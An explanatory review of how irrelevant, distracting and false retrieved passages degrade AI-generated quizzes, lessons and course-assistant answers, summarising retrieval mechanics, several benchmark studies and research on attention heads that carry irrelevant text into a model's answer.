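# How irrelevant and redundant retrieved passages affect AI-generated teaching and assessment material

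## How retrieved text becomes teaching material

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for material related to a request, then passes that material to a language model along with the request. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of existing writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. With retrieval, its output can draw on a chosen textbook or a set of lecture notes as well as on its training and what the user has typed. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the method in 2020, and universities, companies and public bodies have since built it into course assistants, quiz generators and lesson planners.

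*Beyond ChatGPT* (Baule, 2026), a guide for teachers, likens an unaided model to a closed-book exam and RAG to an open-book one. The comparison holds as long as the search finds the right passages, but it can also return text that is off topic, near the topic, repeated or wrong. Researchers call such text noise. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as retrieved content that misleads or that uses up the model's limited capacity without helping. The effect of noise on a quiz question or an explanation depends on how it gets in.

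### From textbook to prompt

Suppose a school has loaded a textbook, some slides and some further reading into a RAG system, and a science teacher asks it for one multiple-choice question on osmosis for a class of 13-year-olds. Osmosis is the movement of water from a more dilute solution to a more concentrated one through a partially permeable membrane, which lets water pass but holds back the dissolved substance.

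Much of the processing happens before the teacher enters a request. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*, O'Regan and Kokaram (2026) describe an assistant they built for a master's course at Trinity College Dublin. They divide the process into an indexing phase, which prepares the documents, and a query phase, which runs at each request.

A whole textbook covers too many subjects to match against one request, so indexing software splits each document into passages. Developers differ on how long these should be. *Ken Utilization Layer* (2025) describes a quiz pipeline with passages of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each passage shares 128 tokens with its neighbour, so that a sentence near the cut is likely to appear whole in one of them. *TeachMateGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) uses a 156-page Bangladeshi science textbook for Class 8, which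 has a chapter on diffusion, osmosis and transpiration. The book was split into windows of 3,600, 1,900 and 1,100 characters, giving 793 passages in total. The large passages keep the context of the chapter, and the small ones isolate single facts. Relying on one size is risky because a passage long enough to hold the definition of osmosis may also include a page on diffusion, while a short one may omit the sentence about which way the water moves.

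An embedding model, a program separate from the one that will write the text, then turns each passage into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In TeachMateGPT, each vector has 1,024 numbers. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A database stores each vector with its passage and usually a note of the passage's origin. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (Gray and Hobbs, 2026) describes Beacon, an assistant for university computing students that records details such as the document title and slide number so that students can check an answer against the slide.

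When the teacher's request arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector as well. The retriever, the search component, compares it with the stored vectors, most often by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖) = Σ qᵢpᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ pᵢ²)

In this formula, q is the vector of the request and p is the vector of a passage. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors leaves only their directions to affect the score, which lies between −1 and 1. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers and the request is (1, 2). A passage at (2, 4) scores 1 because it points in the same direction, one at (2, 1) scores 0.8, and one at (2, −1) scores 0 because it is at a right angle to the request.

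The retriever sorts the passages by score and keeps the top k, a number fixed by the developer. Beacon keeps seven. O'Regan and Kokaram settled on ten after trying out representative questions. Beacon sets no minimum score, so it keeps seven passages even when fewer are good. If the course holds only two passages on osmosis, five others will fill the remaining places.

Many systems refine this step. The Trinity assistant and TeachMateGPT add a keyword search because embeddings can miss an exact technical term. The Trinity assistant also reranks the results, which means it scores them a second time, more carefully, and reorders them.

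Finally, the software assembles the prompt, which is the full text sent to the language model, or generator. In Beacon, the prompt consists of standing instructions, the student's message, the retrieved passages and the relevant part of the earlier conversation. The instructions direct the generator to answer only from the retrieved teaching materials and to avoid speculating where those fall short. But the generator receives these instructions as text, just like the passages. It computes each next word using the whole prompt and what it learned in training, and nothing in this basic design marks which passages contain the answer and which are filler.

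### Five passages on osmosis

With k set to 5, imagine that the teacher's request brings back the following.

| Passage | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A | The textbook's definition of osmosis | Answer passage: it contains what the task needs |
| B | A slide that repeats the definition | Redundant passage: it adds nothing to A |
| C | Diffusion, from the same chapter | Distracting passage: close in topic, but without the definition |
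| D | A university text on osmotic pressure | Distracting passage: on the subject, but without an account that the class could use |
| E | A page on reverse osmosis in water treatment | Distracting passage: close in wording, about another process |

None of the five passages states anything false about osmosis, and all are at least loosely related to it, unlike, say, a page on the French Revolution. They can still do harm. E describes reverse osmosis, in which a pump forces water through a membrane from the concentrated side to the dilute side, so an answer key based on E would get the direction of osmosis backwards. D may well define osmosis, but in terms of chemical potential, which few 13-year-olds have learned about.

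The labels also depend on the task and on which other passages are retrieved. B would be an answer passage if A had not been retrieved. C lacks the definition, but a multiple-choice question also needs wrong options, and confusing osmosis with diffusion is a mistake worth testing for. TeachMateGPT draws both the correct answer and the wrong options from retrieved textbook text, so in a similar system C could supply a good wrong option. It could also lead the generator to describe dissolved particles crossing the membrane in the option meant to be correct.

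### Similar is not the same as useful

Cosine similarity compares the vectors of two pieces of text, so it reflects the age of the class or the purpose of the question only as far as the wording of the request shifts its vector. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) credits William Cooper with separating topical relevance (the document concerns the subject of the query) from utility (the document helps the person who asked) in 1971. In RAG, the generator is the immediate user of the document, so the paper defines utility by whether a passage improves what the generator writes. Under this definition, a passage can be on topic without being useful.

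The experimental evidence comes from general factual questions, mostly about people, places and products, rather than from course material. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared retrievers' scores for pairs of documents that differed in one controlled feature, using 250 queries per feature. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, put the key sentence at the start, matched a name exactly or repeated it. When the query asked who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a document that repeated the title three times and mentioned mixed reviews outscored one that named the publisher in the middle of sentences about a Nigerian town. When several such features were combined, even the best retrievers scored the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. That figure is a worst case, since Fayyaz and colleagues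 designed the documents to exploit these weaknesses. The retrievers they tested, such as Contriever and Dragon+, are also no longer recent. The mechanism carries over easily enough to the classroom example, where a page on reverse osmosis uses the word "osmosis" in every other line, while the textbook may define it once, halfway through a passage on plant roots.

Newer retrievers also have this problem. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers, including two sizes of the more recent Qwen3-Embedding. Retrievers of this type are built from language models, whose training has already made some answers more probable than others. Avigad and colleagues measured that preference for 1,000 facts per retriever, then had each retriever score two one-sentence passages. In the harder version, one passage stated the relation that the query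 asked about but gave an unexpected answer, while the other contained the expected answer but stated a different relation. In all eight retrievers, a stronger prior preference tended to shift the scores further towards the passage with the expected answer. The correlations in this version were weak, from 0.13 to 0.30, and the passages were far simpler than a textbook page. The finding still suggests that when a course uses its own convention or a recently revised fact, the retriever may favour a passage with the better-known answer.

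Similarity is a loose guide to usefulness. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) measured usefulness as the relative change in answer quality when the generator received the retrieved text, and found a small positive correlation between how well results ranked and how useful they were.

### What teachers and students use it for

Course assistants respond to students' questions directly, with no teacher checking the output first. At Trinity, a class of 43 students sent 1,889 queries in seven weeks. Some assistants avoid giving answers outright. *BLADE* (2026), for example, describes a generation module designed to put evidence first, with citations to textbook excerpts and timestamped lecture transcripts. Students' questions are often short and depend on earlier messages. O'Regan and Kokaram found that mid-conversation messages such as "what is the main reason"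 retrieved poor passages because they don't name a subject to search for. Beacon addresses this by rewriting each follow-up as a self-contained query before searching.

When AI writes quizzes and exams, the teacher usually sees the output before students do, but the task has more parts than answering a student's question. A multiple-choice question in TeachMateGPT needs a question text, four options and exactly one correct answer, all at the difficulty the teacher asked for. The request may also be broader. For example, the pipeline in *Ken Utilization Layer* searches with the learning goals for the week.

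Lesson drafting works with larger units. *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, an official transparency record from December 2024, describes a tool made by Oak National Academy, a public body in England. Aila searches a collection drawn from about 10,000 existing lessons, a reranking model orders the results, and the teacher decides whether to base the new lesson on one of them. Only the lessons the teacher selects go into the prompt. Neither Beacon nor the Trinity assistant includes a person in the retrieval step. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* summarises a randomised trial in 86 schools in autumn 2025. Teachers with Aila saved about 49 minutes a week and their resources were no worse than those of teachers without it, though many adapted the output before using it. The trial did not compare Aila with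 and without retrieval, so it cannot show how much of the result came from the retrieved lessons.

### The case for RAG in schools

Supporters of RAG in education present it mainly as a remedy for hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements. In *Understanding the 'Ai' in Aila*, Searle (2024), a product manager at Oak, credits retrieval from expert-written, curriculum-aligned lessons with a significant reduction in hallucinations. A systematic survey, *Retrieval-augmented generation for educational application* (2025), states in its abstract that the approach improves factual accuracy. *Teachers to get more trustworthy AI tech*, a UK government press release from August 2024, reported 92% accuracy when models had access to education data and 67% when they did not, but did not specify the task. There is less independent support. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional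 Materials*, published in September 2026 and based on a scan of ten US providers, found that evidence had not kept pace with claims about products.

Calling the output "reliable" conflates three properties. Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support the output, whether or not those passages are true. Correctness means that the output is true or matches the accepted answer. Suitability means that the output fits the course, the learner's level and the purpose of the task.

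In the osmosis example, a question can have some of these qualities without the others. A question whose answer key follows the page on reverse osmosis is faithful to that page but incorrect about osmosis. A question on calculating osmotic pressure could be faithful and correct but useless to the class. A generator could also produce a correct and suitable question from its training alone, which would not be faithful because none of the five passages supports it. Faria and colleagues measured some of these qualities separately, using an automatic score for faithfulness and ratings from three science teachers for "pedagogical alignment". *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus tutor called CourseChat, points out that even a valid link to a textbook passage can accompany a wrong interpretation of the conditions in that passage.

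Spelled out, the usual argument for RAG in schools has four premises:

1. The course material is correct.
2. The search returns what the task needs.
3. The generator relies on that material and is not moved by the rest of what the search returns.
4. Text that agrees with the course material suits the learner.

Conclusion: the output is reliable.

The first three premises are meant to make the material correct by keeping it faithful to the right passages. The fourth is meant to make it suitable for the students. For the osmosis question, premise 2 requires that A or B be among the five results, and premise 3 requires that C, D and E not affect the answer key. Premise 4 requires that a 13-year-old be able to answer any question that agrees with the texts the school has loaded, including the university text. Premise 1 depends on the people who wrote and chose the textbook, so whether it holds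 is settled before any search runs. The research on noise mainly concerns the other three.

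## Unrelated, distracting and false passages

The third premise of the case for RAG was that the generator relies on the right material and is not affected by the other results. How well that holds depends on what the other results are. Unrelated passages are about a different subject from the request. Distracting passages, such as C, D and E in the osmosis example, are close to the request in topic or wording but lack what the task needs. False passages are wrong about what was asked, such as a misprinted worksheet in which osmosis carries water towards the more dilute side.

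Most evidence on the effects of unrelated, distracting and false passages comes from tests that use short factual questions with one accepted answer. One test uses academic multiple-choice questions, and another takes some of its material from students' conversations with an AI tutor.

### Hard cases

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) give an example of a distracting passage in *The Power of Noise*. Asked for the colour of Napoleon's horse, the retriever returns a passage on the colour of a horse that belonged to his first wife, Joséphine. The passage may be entirely true, but it can mislead because it gives the colour of a horse from the same household. Passage E is distracting in the same way. It describes reverse osmosis, and would be false only if it said the same about osmosis. A teacher who checked the school's documents for errors would remove the misprinted worksheet but keep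 Passage E.

Passage D, the university text, is distracting only because it is too advanced for the class. If the request had been "which way does water move in osmosis?", researchers in this field would probably call it an answer passage. The experiments below score whether an answer is right, so their figures would show no loss if D led the generator to write a correct question that nobody in the class could answer.

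Some passages mention a wrong answer without endorsing it. A textbook box on common misconceptions might say that many people expect water to move towards the dilute side in osmosis, and then correct them. The box is true, but it still puts the wrong answer into the prompt.

A passage that lacks the answer is not always harmful, either. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that, given the opening "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model Llama-3.1-8B favoured continuations such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first, the model favoured "Spanish" and related words instead. The added sentence contained nothing about Argentina, but it showed that the answer should be a language.

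"Unrelated" also has stricter and looser meanings. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), which examines what irrelevant text does inside a model, requires unrelated text to share no entity, relation or topic with the question. Most experiments use passages drawn at random from a large collection, so a few will be related to the question by chance.

Early work did not sort irrelevant text into these kinds. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems and found that accuracy fell sharply. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, used synthetic problems so that they could control the irrelevant material exactly. This material affected both the steps the models chose and the arithmetic within them. In both studies the irrelevant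 information was part of the problem, where a reader expects everything to matter. A retrieved passage is supplied separately, so there is more reason to discount it.

### A score for distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the yes-or-no label with a score. They give a model one question and one passage that does not contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is then:

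DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

P is the probability the model assigns to declining to answer. If P is 0.9, the passage scores 0.1 and hardly distracts the model. If P is 0.05, the passage scores 0.95, because the model is almost certain to answer from a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In practice, the software reads the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

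The score counts any reply as distraction, even a correct one that the model remembers from training. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to rank passages for the same question, reasoning that memory would raise all of those scores about equally. The score also assumes that the model follows the instruction to decline. Falcon-3-3B often did not, so almost every passage received a high distraction score with that model.

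To study strong distraction they needed passages that scored high, and they collected them in two ways. The first was to search Wikipedia for each question and discard every passage that contained the accepted answer or implied it. The highest-ranked passage left over is a near miss. They did this with and without a reranker. They also built a retriever that avoids the answer on purpose, by changing the vector it searches with:

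E(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λE_D(a)

E_Q(q) is the vector of the question and E_D(a) is the vector of the accepted answer. Subtracting the second from the first directs the search towards the topic but away from the answer, and λ sets the strength of this effect. At λ = 2, the results were so far off topic that they had little distracting effect (0.08 on average). At λ = 0.5, the search returned nearly the same passages as an ordinary search. The team therefore chose λ = 1.

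The second way was to have a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the passages. It wrote four types:

- Related topic: for a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, a passage with his son's.
- Hypothetical: an imagined situation in which the answer would be different.
- Negation: a wrong answer, presented as a misconception.
- Modal: a wrong answer, hedged with "may" or "some believe".

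For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary retrieval followed by reranking produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but another method produced a more distracting one on about 48% of questions. Among the written passages, those with hedged wrong answers were the most distracting on average, and those on related topics were the least. Topic alone may matter less than whether the passage contains a plausible answer.

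Better search alone may not solve the problem, because the answer-free passages that a good retriever returns tend to be misleading. Answer-free passages near the top of the results had higher distracting effects than those further down, and reranking raised the average distracting effect of those in the top five. Reranking also moves answer passages up, so this does not make it a bad choice overall.

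Passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others. In a shorter version of the paper, the rank correlations between pairs of models range from 0.47 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. A developer could therefore test passages on a small, cheap model and expect the results to apply to other models to some extent.

### What a distracting passage costs when the answer is there

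A high score shows that a passage can lead the model to answer when it is the only source. In a course assistant, such a passage will often appear alongside a good one. Amiraz and colleagues tested this combination with questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Each prompt contained the passage with the answer, either alone or with a distracting passage that was weak (a score below 0.2) or hard (above 0.8). They tried both passage orders and averaged the results. They counted a response as correct if it contained the accepted answer.

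| Model | Answer passage alone | With a weak distracting passage | With a hard distracting passage | Loss from the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 points |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 points |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 points |
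| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 points |

A single hard passage lowered scores by 6 to 12 points even though the prompt contained the answer. The smallest model in each family lost the most, but Llama-3.3-70B still lost about 6 points despite having more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest models.

The errors look like ones a hurried student might make. One question asked when the first airbag was put in a car, and the answer passage gave the 1970s. The distracting passage said that in 1987 the Porsche 944 Turbo became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard equipment. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 1987. The sentence it relied on is true but describes a slightly different event from the one in the question, much as E describes a slightly different kind of osmosis.

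Another question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude had written a passage, much like a misconceptions box, saying that many people wrongly believe it was *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer. The same passage hardly distracted Llama-3.3-70B, which scored it at 0.04, so these boxes are probably a greater risk with small models, such as those a school might run on its own computers.

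### Do unrelated passages help?

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues reported that distracting passages lowered accuracy, as expected, but that adding random Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised it by up to 35%. They tested four small models: Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B, MPT 7B and Phi-2. Taken at face value, the result would mean that adding unrelated pages to a prompt about osmosis could improve accuracy.

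*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with Llama 2 and MPT and obtained much the same numbers. Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly from the answer passage alone. Adding one distracting passage cut this to 45.9% when the answer passage came first in the prompt, and to 42.8% when it came last, next to the question. With fourteen random passages and the answer passage next to the question, accuracy was 58.7%, slightly higher than with the answer passage alone. MPT's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 26.8% with six random passages.

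Random passages improved Llama 2's accuracy only under some conditions. Adding a single random passage lowered it from 56.5% to 46.9% or 48.8%, depending on the order of the passages, and in one order the drop was nearly as large as with a distracting passage. When the answer passage was first or in the middle, no number of random passages brought accuracy back to 56.5%. Random passages helped more when the other passages came from a real search. Adding ten of them to five passages from a keyword retriever raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.4%.

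Mazuryk and colleagues then examined the models' replies. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained one. The software cut every reply off at 15 tokens, and the scoring program marked a reply correct only if it contained an accepted answer. A model that began with a preamble could therefore be cut off before it gave the answer. Asked where the surname Mora comes from, one model replied that the answer could be found in a certain document, began to give the title, and stopped there. The reply was marked wrong, although the passage the model had been given described Mora as a Spanish surname.

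The truncation artefact arises when such failures are common with one passage in the prompt and rarer with fifteen. Accuracy then rises as passages are added, although the model is no better at extracting answers from them. Llama 3 8B is an extreme case. It scored 14.6% with the answer passage alone and 68.7% with twelve random passages. With the answer passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a note to extract five tokens, and nearly all of those outputs were wrong.

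The team fixed the set-up one step at a time. They put the prompt into the chat format the models were trained to use, raised the limit to 100 tokens, and removed the five-token demand and the "NO-RES" option from the instruction. In each condition, the answer passage was next to the question.

| Set-up | Llama 2: answer passage alone | Llama 2: plus 14 random | Llama 3: answer passage alone | Llama 3: plus 14 random |
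|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat format added | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

(The first row differs from the earlier Llama 2 figures because these runs used the full-precision model, where the original study had compressed it to save memory.)

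The second row shows that the 15-token limit could also make noise look very harmful. Llama 3's score fell by 32 points when random passages were added, largely because the limit cut off more of its replies. The last row is the only one in which both models reach a reasonable score from the answer passage alone, and there noise no longer helps. Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B behaved similarly. Across the five models, adding fourteen random passages lowered scores by between 0.2 points (Qwen2.5) and 2.6 points (Falcon3).

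The one gain that remained was small. With a different prompt that let the model say it was unsure, adding fourteen random passages raised Qwen2.5's score from 76.1% to 78.4% but lowered Llama 2's by 5 points. For effects this small, the wording of the instruction matters about as much as the passages.

The reproduction leaves some of the dispute open. Mazuryk and colleagues applied their repairs only to random passages added to an answer passage next to the question. They did not retest distracting passages or the condition with real search results, where random text had helped Llama 2 more. The fall from 56.5% to the low or middle forties with distracting passages therefore still comes from tests with the flawed prompt and the 15-token limit. The 6 to 12 points in the table from Amiraz and colleagues are a better estimate of how much one strongly distracting passage lowers a small model's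 accuracy.

### Similar and unrelated material compared directly

Adding a passage makes the prompt both longer and noisier. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *MUDDLE*, using 270 questions about long documents. They kept the source document in every prompt and added two or four others, which were either on a similar topic or random. They checked the similar-topic documents with software and by hand to make sure that none gave the answer away. The random documents came from the similar-topic documents for other questions, so both groups had the same range of lengths.

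| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and 2 similar | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 4 similar | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

At both sizes, gpt-5-mini scored lower with similar documents than with random ones, by 3 and 4 points, and the combined difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016). Grok-4.3 showed a clear drop only with four similar documents, and gemini-3.5-flash's score barely changed. These are small effects from a single run per condition, and the similar documents were slightly longer in total. The largest loss was about 6 points, even though prompts with four extra documents typically ran to more than 120 pages, far longer than a quiz generator would normally use.

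In *UTILMEM*, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) found far larger losses on a different kind of task. Their benchmark tests whether an assistant can use a person's earlier conversations to write a long answer, such as a plan or a summary. One of its five domains is learning support, built from students' exchanges with an AI tutor in an undergraduate course. In the relevant experiment, they put every conversation the task needed into the prompt and then added others. Some of the added conversations shared vocabulary with the useful ones but served another purpose, and the rest came from unrelated domains.

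Two judge models scored each answer against a reference written from the useful conversations alone, with the reference set at 100. With ten similar conversations added, Qwen3-30B scored 48.2, Qwen3-235B scored 59.2 and Qwen3-Max scored 63.1. With ten unrelated conversations instead, their scores were 18.6, 10.4 and 8.2 points higher, respectively. Most of the decline came with the first conversations added, and about two similar ones were enough to lower the score by a quarter. With forty unrelated conversations, scores also fell to between 57 and 60, only a few points above the two larger models' scores with forty similar ones.

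The starting value of 100 needs careful interpretation because it comes from a paraphrase, not a fresh answer. For the condition with nothing added, a judge model lightly paraphrased the reference, which guaranteed a score near the top. A long plan can be good in several ways, so part of the first drop may reflect an answer that was organised differently from the reference. The gap between similar and unrelated material does not have this problem, because both sets of answers were compared with the reference in the same way.

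The task probably explains much of the contrast with MUDDLE. A short factual question has one target, and a model that finds it can ignore everything else. Writing a plan requires selecting and combining information, so each extra conversation is another chance to include something that does not belong. Drafting a lesson or revision guide is more like writing a plan. If the same pattern holds there, figures from factual questions understate the effect of noise on these materials, though neither benchmark tested lesson material.

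### False passages

False passages do the most damage in the studies covered here. In October 2026, Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, published a test based on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. They turned each of about 14,000 questions into a short reference article that gives the correct option, then had Claude 3 Haiku produce corrupted versions. There were four kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity:

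- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.
- A contradiction leaves the correct answer in place and adds a statement that another option is right.
- A numeric typo alters a figure in the correct answer, as a scanning error might.
- "Relevance poisoning" adds filler.

Five models answered 700 of the questions, with up to five retrieved articles each. The figures below average the three levels of severity.

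| Articles available | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| With filler | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| With numeric typos | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| With contradictions | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
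| With false answers | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

Compared with clean articles, the two kinds of false content lowered scores by 10 to 71 points. For a school deciding whether to use RAG, the comparison with no articles is more useful. Every model did worse with false answers in the articles than with no articles, by 4 points for Opus 4.6 and by 53 for Qwen3-32B. Without articles, Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 did, so a model's own knowledge does not guarantee that it will resist a wrong source.

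More obvious contradictions were not always more harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions but about 56% with both the subtlest and the most obvious. A language model assigned the severity levels and no human readers checked them, so the pattern may reflect how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the contradictions as much as how Sonnet read them.

Filler lowered scores by at most 5 points, but the filler articles probably contained answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of the questions from memory and 94.0% with the filler articles, a 52-point gain that would be very unlikely if the articles contained no answers. The small drop therefore does not show that answer-free text on a related topic is nearly harmless.

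The paper's main text describes filler as replacing an article's content, but the appendix shows that Claude 3 Haiku added two or three off-topic sentences to the end and left the correct answer in. The article template names the correct option in a separate sentence and marks it with an asterisk in the list of choices. The filler condition therefore shows that models can copy a clearly labelled answer from a short article with a few irrelevant sentences at the end. It does not test passages like C or E, which contain no correct answer to copy. Llama 3.1 8B still fell to 89.1% with the filler that strayed furthest from the subject, perhaps because the extra sentences changed the article's vector and the retriever missed the article.

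The same template probably exaggerates the harm of false answers. Each article repeats the exam question and presents its answer as established knowledge, and few textbook errors are so direct. Each condition also had only one version of each article, so the retriever had no second source on the same question that could have corrected the first. In Yang, Ma and Du's mixed condition, the retriever could return any version, and about 79% of what it returned was corrupted. Accuracy there ranged from 74.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 95.0% for Opus 4.6. However, half of the corrupted versions contained filler or typos and still pointed to the right option.

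### Newer models, and the missing answer

Most of these tests use models that are at least a generation old. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Its questions are about charts, tables and page layouts in reports, manuals and research papers, and the models see images of the pages. In one condition, a model receives only the pages that people had marked as containing the evidence. In another, it works through the entire document, in batches if the document is long.

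When the models read everything, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.8 points lower (75.4% instead of 80.2%), Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.3 points lower and Opus 5.5 scored 2.6 points lower. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 18 points, from 74.0% to 56.0%. These averages must understate the loss on longer documents, because a third of the benchmark's questions come from single-page documents, which have nothing extra to read. Because the models read in batches, the results also reflect the whole procedure, not just resistance to noise.

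The same three new models lost 6 to 8 points when given three retrieved pages instead of the marked ones. Sourati and colleagues traced most of this loss to searches that missed some of the evidence. When the retriever found all of it, the loss was small. The two Gemini 2.5 models still lost a lot even then, often citing the correct page but taking the wrong value from it. For the newest models in this test, extra pages are a minor problem as long as the right page is among them.

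If a student asks a course assistant about something the course documents do not cover, a retriever that always returns a fixed number of passages will return only related ones that lack the answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), measures the effect of such passages. The developers asked factual questions with and without related documents that lacked the answer. The documents lowered scores by 30 to 40% relative to having no documents. Extra training on such examples cut the loss to 10%. Without that training, a model that could answer half the questions correctly from memory would answer only 30 to 35% correctly when given the documents.

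## What an irrelevant passage changes inside the model

Documents that lack the answer can stop a model from giving answers it would otherwise have given from memory. A false passage has an obvious effect because it gives the model a wrong answer to copy, but a sentence on another subject contains no competing answer, so its effect needs a different explanation. Researchers have looked for one inside small models whose weights are public, mostly using one-line facts, school arithmetic and encyclopaedia questions. None of the experiments used documents from a real course.

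### Logits and attention heads

To choose each token it writes, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₜ is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the logit of "Berlin" falls by 1.1 and nothing else changes. Its probability relative to any other token drops to about a third, because exp(−1.1) ≈ 0.33. This changes the answer only if the logit of "Berlin" was less than 1.1 above the next highest. A lead of 0.8 would become a deficit of 0.3, while a lead of 5 would shrink to 3.9.

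The logits come from the vector that the model holds for the last token of the prompt. It holds one vector for every token and revises them all in a series of layers. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from one token's vector to another's. For the last token, each head gives every token in the prompt a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds the resulting mixture to the last token's vector:

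output of a head = Σ (weight of token p × information taken from token p)

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. A retrieved passage can affect the next word only through these heads, so researchers look for its influence there.

### "Computers are useful"

*The Intrusion Pathway* (November 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and tracks the logit of "Berlin" when another sentence comes before the prompt.

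| Text placed before the prompt | Kind | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Contains the answer | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Same relation, other country | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | Single random word | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | Unrelated | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Unrelated, longer | −2.3 |
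| The capital of Germany is Munich. | False | −2.6 |

In a single prompt, five words about computer simulations did almost as much damage as a false statement about Germany. Averaged over many facts, a short unrelated sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five.

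The team first checked whether the extra sentence erases what the model has recalled about Germany, and found that the vector for "Germany" carries practically the same associated information as before. The heads that pick out answers from context don't select the extra sentence either. They gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer in a matching sentence.

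Other heads copy words from the added sentence into the last token's vector, whether or not they are relevant to the question. That explains why "computers" gains, but not why the logit of "Berlin" falls. To find the heads involved, the team multiplied each head's attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct support for the right answer. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the layers.

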